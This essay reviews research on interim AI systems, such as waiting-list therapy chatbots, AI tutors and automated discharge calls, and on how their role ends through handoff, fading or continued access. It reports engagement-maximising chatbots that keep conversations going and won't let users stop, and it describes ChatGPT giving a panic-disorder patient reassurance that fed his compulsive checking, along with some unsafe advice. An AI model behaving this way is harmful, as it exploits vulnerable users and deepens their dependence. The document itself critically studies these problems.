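# Designing AI for temporary roles that end in a handoff

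## Interim AI roles and what a good ending involves

An interim AI is an AI system that an organisation deploys to help someone until a human takes over or the person can manage alone. For example, health services offer chatbots to people waiting for therapy, and hospitals use automated calls to check on patients who have just gone home. An interim AI may use much the same technology as a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but it should become unnecessary. The exit is when a person stops using the system, whatever comes after it.

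*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reported that no major platform for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, had deliberately designed an ending. Users got silence, unexpected changes or a boilerplate announcement. This finding applies only partly to a hospital's calling software, which is very different from a chatbot partner. Therapists, teachers and doctors have worked out in some detail what they owe a person when their help stops, and their rules are a reasonable place to start.

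### Three gaps

The therapy case is a London trial reported in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026). The trial offered a chatbot called Wysa to adults on the waiting list for NHS Talking Therapies, a public service that treats depression and anxiety. Patients got a text message with a download link. In the app they could chat, work through exercises and videos, and fill in the same depression and anxiety questionnaires that the service uses. The app sent their scores directly to the patient record and could raise safety alerts. Human help began while patients still had the chatbot on their phones. The 46 patients who completed the follow-up had on average nearly six NHS sessions during the trial's twelve weeks.

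A school that cannot fill a mathematics post might have a class work with an AI tutor, under a rota of substitutes, until somebody takes the job. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a tutor might behave. The tutor highlights the line where a pupil lost a minus sign, then moves from corrections to hints and finally to no cues as the pupil improves. When a pupil keeps repeating a misconception or becomes too frustrated, it pauses and hands control to the teacher. In a class with no permanent teacher, there may be nobody to take over. The tutor's role could also end in two ways, with the new teacher taking over or the pupil learning enough algebra to work without it, and these may happen months apart.

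After a hospital stay, there is a gap between care on the ward and whatever care follows at home. Clinicians make follow-up calls, usually within 24 to 72 hours, to check medicines, repeat the discharge instructions, catch complications and confirm appointments, according to *Early Post-discharge Telephone Follow-Up in a Psychiatric ED*. Automated calls can do some of this. A systematic review, *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, describes a study in which an automated system phoned 6,867 discharged patients with five questions. Of those who answered all five, 5.0% were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 8.4% of those who did not respond. This difference does not show that the calls reduced readmissions, because people too ill or disorganised to answer may also be more likely to be readmitted.

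### Four exits

The simplest exit to describe is a handoff to a named human. In a handoff, a human takes over the support, with or without information from the AI. In a warm handoff, the person meets the next helper before the first one leaves. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a waiting-list chatbot write an intake summary and symptom profile for the therapist to read before the first session, while a clinician or care coordinator stays responsible for the patient throughout. A booking alone is not yet a handoff, because even a well-prepared transfer can fail through non-attendance, which means missing a booked appointment without cancelling it.

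Other people leave because they can now manage by themselves, for example when a pupil can solve the equations or a patient takes the right tablets at the right times. Before they leave, an AI can reduce its help in two ways that are easy to confuse. Fading means reducing help as the person shows they can do without it. Tapering means reducing contact on a schedule, whatever the person has shown, so a tutor scheduled to finish in week eight stops helping then even if the pupil still cannot factorise.

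A person may also leave the AI for other people, such as friends, relatives or a peer group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want AI companions to serve as bridges to these relationships, with clearly fictional role-play that lets users practise conversations they then have with real people. They cite early evidence that such practice can transfer. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recommends that designers build in routes for safe withdrawal and redirection, so that the AI complements human care rather than displacing it. Nobody takes on a professional duty in this kind of handoff, so it is easy to arrange but hard to verify.

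In the remaining exit, the AI's role ends while the person still needs help and no human is available to take over. This exit deserves more attention than the others because it is most likely where interim AI is most attractive. Kabrel and colleagues justify putting AI into the neglected parts of mental health care by pointing out that at many stages "the best available human" is nobody. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, call the result a scalability paradox, in which services deploy these tools because clinicians are scarce, but the usual safeguards for ending their use require a clinician.

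Whether a human will take over affects almost every later judgement about exits. A firm end date is sensible when a therapist starts on Monday, but it may be cruel when the clinic has stopped taking new patients. A planned handoff can also become an exit with no replacement, as when a teaching post stays empty for a second year or patients report chest pain to an automated line whose alerts nobody reads. Evidence from services where a human eventually takes over may be of little use in places where no one will. Kelly and colleagues add that the loss falls hardest on people in rural or poor areas, who have the fewest substitutes.

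Some people do not want a handoff. Kabrel and colleagues expect that a significant portion of people will never use the formal mental health system, partly by choice, because a general-purpose chatbot seems good enough to them. These people are not waiting for other care, so it is not obvious that ending the AI's role without a replacement wrongs them in the way it wrongs somebody who has waited months for an appointment.

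### What therapists, teachers and doctors ask of an ending

Psychotherapists call the ending of treatment "termination" and treat it as a phase of the work. Kelly and colleagues describe a planned termination as one in which therapist and client review progress, consolidate gains and prepare for the client's supported move out of therapy. Preparation seems to affect how clients take the ending. In a qualitative study cited by Kelly and colleagues, clients who had agreed on the ending with their counsellor felt ready and found it natural, while those whose counsellor imposed it felt less ready, disappointed and worried. Clients can grieve even after a good ending, so sadness at parting is weak evidence that someone mishandled the ending.

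The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. They must first counsel the client about the ending and suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the actions of the client or whoever pays for the treatment make this impossible. They may also end therapy if the client, or someone connected with the client, threatens them. The association is revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, lists a discussion of the current draft. *Termination and Abandonment*, guidance from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, adds that therapists who turn out to lack the competence a client needs must still provide a proper ending, with counselling and any necessary referrals.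 By the same reasoning, a service could not simply close the conversation when its chatbot meets a problem beyond its scope.

Kelly and colleagues want AI interventions to follow the code's rule by discussing the ending early on and offering alternative resources for afterwards. The rule fits AI awkwardly because it makes an exception for clients who just stop coming, which is very easy to do with an app. It also asks only for suggestions, so a list of five full clinics could satisfy it and still leave the client without care. Kelly and colleagues concede that human therapy ideally ends by negotiation between two people, one of whom has professional duties, whereas an AI service often ends because a grant ran out or a company changed its policy. The organisation that deploys the system would therefore have to take on those duties.

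Teachers have a different model, scaffolding, which takes its name from the temporary structure that builders put up around a building. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, picked out three key characteristics:

- Contingency: the teacher fits the help to what the pupil understands at that moment.
- Fading: the teacher gives less help over time.
- Transfer of responsibility: the pupil ends up in charge of the task.

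Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, describe a rule for contingent support from earlier research on tutoring, in which the tutor takes more control after a failure and less after a success. The usual explanation is that too much help leads pupils to process the material superficially, without connecting it to what they already know, while too little overloads them and also prevents that connection. The researchers tested contingent support with 30 Dutch teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 in a five-lesson project on the European Union. Closely fitted help raised achievement more than loosely fitted help when groups worked alone for long stretches, once the analysis allowed for pupils' effort. When the teacher came by often, loosely fitted help did better. Contingency therefore doesn't guarantee learning, and the experiment did not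 isolate fading, the property that matters most for an exit.

Doctors emphasize continuity of care, the principle that someone should remain responsible for a patient who moves between settings. In *Ending a Treatment Relationship*, Psychiatric News reminds psychiatrists that abandoning a patient is unethical and can lead to a malpractice claim. It lists the practical questions that follow: how many referrals to offer, how much medication to prescribe for the transition, and how many refills are safe without an appointment. It also notes that few psychiatrists are taking new patients, which makes all of these harder. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to automated follow-up in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*. They require a staff member, such as a nurse coordinator, pharmacist or social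 worker, to be responsible for every outgoing check-in and to have a target response time, arguing that the calls otherwise produce unresolved alerts.

The three professions set different conditions for stopping. The psychologist's rule is based on need, benefit and harm, the teacher's on what the pupil can do, and the doctor's on whether someone else has taken over the patient's care. None of these rules relies on a date alone.

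### Reliance, dependence and engagement

An interim AI is only useful if people rely on it. A patient who uses an app every night to get through a bad month, or a pupil who asks for a hint on each problem, may be getting the intended help. Dependence is reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to manage without the AI, or to turn to people. Hours of use don't show whether reliance has become dependence. Kelly and colleagues use "dependency" more broadly, for any psychological reliance on the agent for support or daily coping. They separate it from grief at losing the agent and from addiction-like use, which involves preoccupation and loss of control. They treat the addiction-like pattern as a hypothesis because it is not a formal diagnosis.

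Grief overlaps with separation distress, the sadness or unease that people report at parting from an AI. A person can feel this distress and still cope perfectly well, while a pupil can feel nothing when the tutor goes and then fail the test. Researchers therefore need withdrawal tests, which measure what people do or feel after the AI has gone. But Kelly and colleagues point out that symptoms that return after an app closes might reflect a relapse, the loss of something useful, or benefits that were never going to last. To show dependence, researchers would want to know that people ended up worse off than if they had never had the AI.

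The user's circumstances matter too. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of them through diaries and repeat interviews. Several had lost or given up therapy because of cost. One, who often spent hours at a time with a chatbot, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when cutting back and called it an addiction. But the researchers warn that what looks like overreliance may reflect other support having failed or never existed. None of the 18 was using a system built for a temporary role, so the study is better evidence of the pressures on such a system than of how well one would work.

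The main pressure against a good ending is commercial. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions loses a customer each time an interim AI succeeds. Engagement measures how much and how long people use a system, not whether it helps them, so a pupil who has learned algebra looks the same in the company's data as one who gave up. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues complained that each chat ended in more questions and that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word", even after they had told it to stop. The researchers argue that weak ways of ending a conversation help retain users. They contrast this with clinical care, which leaves intervals between sessions so that patients can build coping skills on their own.

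The strength of the conflict depends on who pays and for what. A hospital that wants fewer readmissions has no reason to prolong its calls, though a supplier whose contract is up for renewal may still prefer to show heavy use. Low engagement is not a good sign in itself, either. Kabrel and colleagues think the largest open question about therapy chatbots may be whether people stay with them long enough to benefit. An interim AI has to keep people engaged long enough to do its work and then let the engagement end, so a measure that always rewards more engagement will misjudge the ending.

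There are three views about what to do. One is to plan the AI's exit from the start, with a named successor or a clear standard of ability. The waiting-list proposals of Kabrel and colleagues come close to this, although they would also bring AI back after treatment. Another is to keep the AI available. Kelly and colleagues, who supply much of the case for planned endings, think that long-term continuation may be preferable to even the best-designed discontinuation. The third is to keep AI out of the gap altogether. Vecchione and colleagues supply much of the support for that view, though they themselves ask for accountability for design and incentives. The disagreement depends largely on a few questions of fact, including whether a human actually arrives and whether time with the AI makes people more or less likely to turn up and use that human's help. It also depends on whether long use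 weakens skills or the willingness to ask other people, whether ending the AI's role does more harm than continuing it, and whether filling the gap relieves the pressure on whoever ought to be closing it.

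## The case for a planned exit

Supporters of a planned exit have two different endings in mind. The AI may hand the person off to a professional, whose help it tries to make more effective, or the person may become independent.

### Weeks and months of waiting

Kabrel and colleagues make the fullest case for exit to a professional. They compare it with the help people get now, which is very little for those on a waiting list. For *Waiting Lists for Psychotherapy and Provider Attitudes Toward Low-Intensity Treatments* (2022), Peipert, Krendl and Lorenzo-Luaces surveyed 141 therapists and other mental health professionals. Among the 106 who described what they did for people waiting, 95% took contact details and 83% gave referrals elsewhere, but only 27% offered brief education about mental health and 12% suggested an app. Most respondents were willing to offer some form of self-help, so they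 don't seem to object to it in principle.

Kabrel and colleagues put American waits for therapy at two weeks to several months, averaging about seven weeks, and German waits at four to five months. They cite Peipert and colleagues for the seven-week average, but the therapists in that study estimated nearly 13 weeks, up from about nine before the COVID-19 pandemic. These are the therapists' own guesses, but if they are roughly right, the wait is longer than the argument requires. *Cognitive behavioral group therapy for patients with physical diseases* cites survey data from 8,620 German outpatient psychotherapists showing an average wait of 12.5 weeks for a first consultation and 23.4 weeks for the first session of therapy. Since 2016, England has aimed to treat 75% of people referred for talking therapy within six weeks. According to *You're on the waiting list*, a study of young adults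 in the UK, the service reportedly meets its targets, yet in some areas half of those referred have waited up to 162 days for both a first consultation and a second session.

Kabrel and colleagues also say that people generally get worse while they wait. The evidence for this is mixed, and some of the studies they cite don't support the claim. *The Effects of Waiting for Treatment* (2016) pooled 30 trials of treatments for social anxiety disorder, in which some participants waited 10.6 weeks on average while others got treatment. Those who waited improved very slightly (g = 0.128, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small). In *The effects of waiting time for outpatient psychotherapeutic interventions on patient-reported outcomes*, Kranes, Münchenberg and colleagues (2026) found that, across eight studies, the severe symptoms of 273 people with eating disorders barely changed while they waited.

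*Worse off by waiting for treatment?* (van Dijk, Meijer and colleagues, 2023) studied 715 Dutch outpatients with depression and found no link between the length of the wait and how symptoms changed during it. But patients who had waited longer improved less in their first six months of treatment, even after the researchers adjusted for severity and suicidality. The clearest support for deterioration comes from psychosis. *The impact of waiting time on patient outcomes* examined early intervention services in England and found that longer waits were associated with worse outcomes, especially when people waited more than three months. Frenk Peeters, who worked on the Dutch study, said in Maastricht University's *Care that can't wait* that people in healthcare had called long waits harmful without hard data.

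On this evidence, a wait of two or three months leaves most people with common disorders about as ill as they were. The trials may understate the harm, since volunteers usually know when their treatment will start and ordinary patients often don't. Some of the harm also seems to appear later, when treatment works less well or patients miss their first appointment. In *While they wait*, a survey of Australian adolescents seeking help for anxiety or depression, 24 of the 164 who were still waiting said they were unlikely to go to their first session. Over half of the 24 blamed the length of the wait, and four said they felt better and no longer needed the session. Of those who had finished waiting, 96% said they had attended, though the survey may have missed people who gave up.

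If people mostly stay the same while they wait, there is less decline for a waiting-list AI to prevent and more reason to use it to help people attend treatment and benefit from it. This fits Kabrel and colleagues' design better than their own claim about deterioration does.

### What the AI would do during the wait

Much of the design is preparation. In therapy, role induction means telling clients what to expect and how to take part. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) write that this can cover the therapist's role and how it differs from a friend's, the limits of confidentiality, the reasons for the method, and what clients can do if they don't feel supported. A client who expects homework, for example, is less likely to be put off when the therapist sets some. *Role Induction* (2023), a meta-analysis of 17 experiments with adults in individual therapy, suggests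 that role induction reduces dropout and improves results at the end of treatment, but not midway through.

Kabrel and colleagues also propose that the AI use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing. They rely on two studies from 2006, a randomised pilot with people about to start cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety and a multisite study of people seeking treatment for substance abuse. A short conversation before the first session might also raise people's expectations of therapy. Patients who expect more from therapy tend to have somewhat better outcomes, but this is a correlation. Low expectations may partly reflect how ill someone is or how badly earlier treatment went, so raising them might not improve outcomes. Kabrel and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the conversation raises expectations, much as drug developers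 check that a drug reaches the bloodstream before testing whether it works.

People can need nine to 13 sessions before they improve meaningfully, so a few exercises while they wait for treatment might give them a head start. Human counsellors have already tried single-session consultations in which people on waiting lists planned one achievable change, and symptoms fell.

Meanwhile the AI would track symptoms and alert intake staff when a score or a sign of risk crosses a set threshold. The patient may not have a therapist yet, so an intake coordinator would have to respond. AI has been tested more for this monitoring than for the preparation. Kabrel and colleagues cite a chatbot whose results on a standard depression questionnaire agreed closely with the written version, and the London trial of Wysa sent scores to the patient record. But for a correct score to help the patient, the coordinator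 must see the alert and respond effectively, and Kabrel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed comprehensive, validated protocols for recognising risk and escalating it.

The case for preparation therefore rests on trials of human-delivered methods, and most of the chatbot versions have not been tested. The closest to an exception is *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot that gave one session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. The outcomes included motivation for change or treatment. Kabrel and colleagues conclude that a health system with AI built in would be "demonstrably" better than one without, but that word is too strong given how many proof-of-concept studies they themselves call for.

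The approach could extend to hospitals and schools. An automated caller could tell a discharged patient what the follow-up appointment is for and which symptoms to mention, and an AI tutor could tell a class how the new teacher plans to run lessons. Both uses seem sensible, but trials with psychotherapy clients can't show that either would work.

### People who turn to AI in a crisis

The design assumes that talking to an AI can move people towards other people. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the AI hasn't been designed to do this. They recruited 53 adults in the United States who had turned to a conversational AI during a mental health crisis, through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation. Each wrote an account of the most memorable time they had done so. About two thirds had used ChatGPT.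 The researchers coded every account for what set off the crisis, why the person chose AI, what they asked for and what they did next. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians.

Afterwards, 60% of respondents took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a peer. One described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that got them to morning, when they could call their therapist. Another 16% went to sleep. None reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it, and one respondent found the repetition frustrating.

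The 60% includes people who used a coping technique on their own, and only 38% sought out another person. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have called a friend or a therapist anyway. Respondents also came through a mental health organisation, and 79% were satisfied with the AI, so the sample may be missing people whom a chatbot had drawn away from others. The accounts show that AI use and human contact can go together, but they don't establish that one led to the other.

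People's reasons for choosing AI complicate the plan further. About a third had no access to a professional or peer at the time, which is the gap Kabrel and colleagues want to fill. But a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to be a burden. A handoff sends these people back to what they were avoiding, so an available appointment won't be enough to get them to attend.

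Ajmani and colleagues distinguish between AI that serves as a bridge to human support and AI that becomes a substitute and prevents human connection. They admit that the two can be hard to tell apart. One respondent regularly relied on a chatbot to get out of bed and found this embarrassing. To help AI serve as a bridge, the researchers want it to build people's readiness to seek help, because a referral is little use to someone who isn't ready to act on it. The chatbot would help the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say, rather than only giving a helpline number. The researchers add that such conversations may be unsuitable when somebody needs immediate escalation.

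### Leaving people able to manage

Those who favour exit to independence judge an AI by whether people come to need it less. By that standard, a tutor can succeed even if the school never fills the post, and an automated caller succeeds when patients know which symptoms mean they should return to hospital. For somebody on a waiting list, success might mean being able to stop worry from building at night, or having two friends to ring. The ending depends on what the person can do, so the plan still makes sense when no professional will take over.

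The case for a planned exit is both practical and moral. Peipert and colleagues cite researchers who think that doubling the number of providers overnight would reduce the burden of common mental disorders only a little. If they are right, hiring more therapists can't be the whole answer, and people need help that leaves them with something they can use alone. The moral argument concerns authority. Pendse and colleagues note that therapists often tell clients to see themselves as the experts on their own experience, whereas chatbot users can come to treat the answers as instructions. They want a chatbot to explain its role and limits as soon as someone asks about mental health. They also suggest that it ask, with consent, how the person socialises offline and who they are close to, so that it can later bring up those people as a source of support. These steps would let the chatbot start preparing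 for its exit during the first conversation.

Ajmani and colleagues define success as helping the user move to some positive action, ideally in a way that lasts and doesn't leave the user dependent on the AI. Measuring this requires data from outside the AI, which raises privacy problems. They count contact with people as action, but coping techniques only as preparation for it. Someone who put more weight on independence would also count the 22% who used a coping technique as successes. The survey can't settle which view is better because it didn't check how these people were doing weeks later.

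Independence can also be temporary. Kabrel and colleagues note that depression often recurs and that the benefits of therapy tend to shrink after it ends, so they want AI check-ins after treatment. A person might meet every standard for leaving in June and need help again in November, so the exit plan has to let people return. The AI also can't rely on natural recovery, because people on waiting lists change so little on average. It has to teach people something that lasts, and whether gradually reducing help achieves this is a separate question.

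### What the plan takes for granted

A handoff to a professional fails if no professional takes over. Kabrel and colleagues partly address this by keeping a clinician or coordinator responsible for the patient and suggesting that early low-intensity help might ease the bottleneck later in care. They also accept that some digital treatments can work largely without clinical monitoring, such as Rejoyn for symptoms of depression and reSET-O for opioid use disorder. But these follow a fixed protocol, and Kabrel and colleagues think open-ended chatbots belong, for now, within care that a clinician manages. They haven't said what a chatbot should do when there is no clinician.

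The English figures suggest a less obvious risk, that the AI leaves too soon. If the first consultation comes on time but the next session takes months, an AI that leaves at the first appointment creates a new gap. Tying the exit to the start of regular treatment would be safer.

Coordinators may not have time for the alerts. Kabrel and colleagues raise this objection themselves, describing coordinator roles as overstretched, poorly paid and subject to high turnover. They say that unless services fund the human review properly, the bottleneck will just move from clinicians to coordinators. They propose keeping each review short, with a clear decision at the end, and imagine a new kind of health professional who supervises clinical AI. Neither idea helps a clinic that can't fill its existing jobs. The workload also depends on the alert threshold. People in the eating disorder studies started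 their wait with high scores that stayed high, so an alert set at a fixed level of severity could flag much of the waiting list. An alert set at a marked worsening would flag fewer people, but it would miss those who were in danger from the beginning.

The remaining worry is that a chatbot with a health service's approval will make people more comfortable with chatbots in general, including ones with no clinician behind them. Kabrel and colleagues call this concern legitimate, but reply that general chatbots are spreading anyway, and there is good evidence that they are. People with mental health disorders interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) described using them late at night and while waiting for professional care. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found some people using ChatGPT to get more out of human therapy. They used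 it to choose topics for their next session, practise exercises and deal with minor concerns so that they could save the session for major ones.

Approved tools might still add to the trend. Kabrel and colleagues think the more useful question is whether people will prefer a supervised tool, and they accept that it can't be much harder to reach or use than ChatGPT. But one person in the crisis study chose ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort", and Pendse and colleagues warn that adding explanations and questions might put people off. The steps that prepare someone for an exit could therefore make the approved tool less attractive than ChatGPT. ChatGPT will also still be on the patient's phone when the service switches off its own tool, so a planned exit from one AI may only move the person to another without a planned exit.

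## The case for keeping the AI available

If patients can open ChatGPT as soon as a service switches off its own chatbot, the service needs a good reason to switch it off. The arrival of a human helper would be one, but many people have no such helper to wait for. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory built the therapy chatbot Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Other people could see a therapist but would rather not. For both groups, the AI is worth keeping if it is better than whatever they would have without it, even if it doesn't match a good therapist.

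Taking support away can also do harm. Kelly and colleagues expect that some people will grieve, lose confidence in coping alone or relapse, and that an ending that seems arbitrary could make people trust mental health services less in general. The evidence for relapse is thin. They cite a trial of Woebot, an early scripted chatbot, as finding that depressive symptoms returned in some users who abruptly lost access. But the trial measured improvement over only two weeks, which gave users very little time to come to rely on the chatbot.

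### Continuing after therapy

Although Kelly and colleagues spend most of their paper on how to end AI support well, they suspect that continuing it would often be better. In the arrangement they describe, a client finishes therapy, or cuts back to occasional sessions, and keeps using the AI. The system notifies the therapist if the client shows signs of relapse. The therapist and client discuss this option early in treatment and decide on it together. The client keeps a support that works, and the therapist hears about trouble sooner. They offer this as an ethical judgement and have no trial comparing continuing with ending.

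Their arrangement also assumes that there is a therapist. If someone turned to the AI because no therapist was available, the system has nobody to notify. The scalability paradox applies here too, since a clinic that couldn't staff the treatment is unlikely to have clinicians free when it ends to judge who is at risk, arrange referrals and respond if someone gets worse.

Kelly and colleagues respond by designing safeguards that work without staff, such as automatic detection of crisis language, and adding human review where it is available. They warn that automation won't be enough in every setting, because models change and can behave unexpectedly. Keeping a service running because it can't end safely is not safe by default either, since somebody still has to act when a long-term user is in danger. The shortage of clinicians is therefore a problem whether the service ends or continues.

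The best clinical reason to keep the AI available is the risk of relapse. Kabrel and colleagues cite studies in which aftercare, or follow-up after treatment ends, reduced relapse and helped more of the patients who did relapse get appropriate treatment. Health systems provide little aftercare because of its cost. Kabrel and colleagues illustrate the gap with a typical year in which a patient waits three months for therapy, has weekly sessions for three months, and would benefit from aftercare for the remaining six.

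Kabrel and colleagues propose that the AI check in from time to time with a symptom questionnaire and an open conversation about how the person is doing. It would ask about early warning signs and remind them of the skills that had helped them most in therapy. Since the therapist may have discharged the patient by then, a care coordinator would receive a short summary that flags any deterioration. Kabrel and colleagues think services could introduce the reminders soon, but that tools that tailor clinical content or escalate risk by themselves would probably need approval as medical devices. They still want randomised trials that compare relapses under AI aftercare and ordinary follow-up. Keeping the AI available need not involve much contact, since it might check in only once a month.

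### How long the benefits last

The 2025 Therabot trial recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The chatbot prompted its users every day for four weeks. For the next four weeks it sent no prompts, but users could still start conversations.

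The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that users' scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points after four weeks, compared with 2.63 points in the waiting group. By week eight the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, so users kept their advantage of about three and a half points after the prompts stopped. Their advantage on anxiety also held (d = 0.84, then 0.79, where 0.8 counts as large), but their advantage on concerns about weight shrank from 0.82 to 0.63.

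Dartmouth reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, and Jacobson compares the results with those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot's users did, and the trial assigned no group to a human therapist.

Users rated their working alliance with Therabot, the trust and cooperation a client has with a therapist, about as highly as outpatients rate theirs. They sent 260 messages on average, with increases in the middle of the night, and Jacobson had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". A bond like this may help people stick with treatment, but it also gives them more to lose if their access ends.

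The trial can't show what happens when people lose the chatbot, because users had access throughout. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* reports that the waiting group received Therabot after eight weeks. That ended the randomised comparison, so the trial can't show much about years of use either. Staff supervised the chatbot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. A service that kept Therabot running for years would have to pay for that supervision or do without it.

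Newer studies have followed people for longer. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 977 distressed Israeli students were randomly assigned to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. At the end, Kai's users scored 2.08 points lower than the waiting-list group on a 21-point anxiety scale, and three months later the difference was 2.01 points. The modest effect lasted, though only 64% of the students completed the follow-up, and Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

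*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest follow-up. It tracked 299 American adults using Ash, an app from Slingshot AI, for up to a year. Depression scores were much lower after ten weeks (d = 0.93) and stayed low at 12 months (d = 0.98). However, Slingshot collected the data. The study also had no control group, so some participants may have recovered without the app. It included only people who completed at least one follow-up assessment, and the researchers classed 57% of them as non-responders.

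Ash's usage figures complicate the case for continued access. In the second half of the year, only 35% of participants used Ash at all and the median user sent no messages, yet average scores stayed down. If those gains are real, many people could keep them without continuing to use the app. Those who left also chose when to do so, so the figures are a better argument against imposing an end date than for encouraging people to stay. The people with most to gain from continued access are probably the minority who keep using the AI or come back in a bad month, and we can learn little about them from averages.

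### Three years of panic attacks and ChatGPT

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) describes one person who kept using an AI. It is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher analyses his own experience. Pan, who has panic disorder, documented 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026 and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He also saw a counsellor every month, had a psychiatrist and took prescribed medication.

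He had far fewer full panic attacks over the three years, although milder episodes continued. Some of what ChatGPT told him stayed useful long after the conversation. When his hands and feet went numb during an attack, he feared a stroke, and ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause tingling on both sides of the body. He doesn't recall the symptom troubling him since autumn 2025. He used ChatGPT to prepare questions for his doctor, and he became less afraid of his medication. He called friends and family much less often during attacks but still turned to them when he felt worse. In the last recorded episode, his bandmates helped him through a performance without ChatGPT or medication.

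Pan used ChatGPT for a long time with no obvious loss of ability or human contact. But this is a single case, and Pan is a technology researcher with good access to care who analysed the records alone. Nobody can separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the medication and counselling.

The same records show how a chatbot that is always available can reinforce a disorder. Reassurance lowers fear for a while, but it can also strengthen the belief that the danger was worth checking, which makes another check more likely. Pan once measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour while reporting readings to ChatGPT. It first reassured him about a reading, then pointed out the pattern and told him to stop. The records don't show whether he did. In January 2026, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within a certain range for two or three days. He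 immediately asked whether it was stable now, and ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria.

Other replies carried more direct risks. After Pan took a prescribed sedative, ChatGPT listed its serious side effects, which gave him new symptoms to watch for just as the panic was easing. It once mentioned rebreathing from a paper bag, which current first-aid guidance advises against. Before a flight in 2026, it advised him not to take extra medication but didn't remind him to follow his doctor's instructions. His counsellor worried that AI might agree with him too readily, and that he might withdraw from people if he used it instead of counselling.

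Pan and colleagues respond with design proposals and don't recommend giving up ChatGPT. Even an AI that someone keeps for years has to be able to end a conversation, and one of their proposals is that a chatbot should help people reach a clear end to checking. It should use a clinician's monitoring plan where there is one, and avoid routinely finishing its answers by asking for another symptom or reading.

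### When lasting reliance becomes harmful

One argument for keeping the AI available is that a competent adult is better placed than a service to judge whether the help is worth having, so whoever wants to remove it should have to show that it does harm. Adults use glasses, thyroid tablets and diaries for decades. They may manage badly without them, and the usual response is to make sure they have them. Someone who finds that ten minutes with a chatbot stops a night of worry can fairly ask why a clinic should decide that eight weeks is enough.

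I think that's right as a starting point.

Unlike glasses, though, an AI can change what its users believe or make them less likely to call a friend. A prescriber usually reviews a long-term prescription, so the comparison with medication supports continued access with regular review better than it supports unconditional access.

Such a review would look for signs that reliance has turned into dependence. Using the AI may keep the problem going, as Pan's checking did, or a person may want to cut back and be unable to. The AI's purpose also matters. A patient with heart failure might reasonably want check-in calls for as long as the illness lasts, but a pupil who still needs the tutor to supply every step has not learned the algebra.

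Withdrawal from other people is harder to judge. In the study by Shoshani and colleagues, the loneliest students spent about two hours a week with Kai, roughly twice as long as the least lonely, and anxiety fell more among lonelier students. So heavy use by lonely people is not in itself a sign of harm. But Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that users in a trial of Kai with 995 students became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may have felt well enough not to need it, or Kai may have replaced help that would have done them more good.

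Even when reliance is harmless, no provider can promise that the AI will last, so a service that never intends to impose an ending still has to prepare its users for one. Kelly and colleagues suggest that health systems, insurers or subscriptions could fund long-term access, but any of that funding can end. An AI can also remain available but change substantially in personality or responsiveness, which Kelly and colleagues call "zombie AI". ChatGPT's underlying models, memory features and safety behaviour all changed during Pan's three years.

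## The case against using AI to fill the gap

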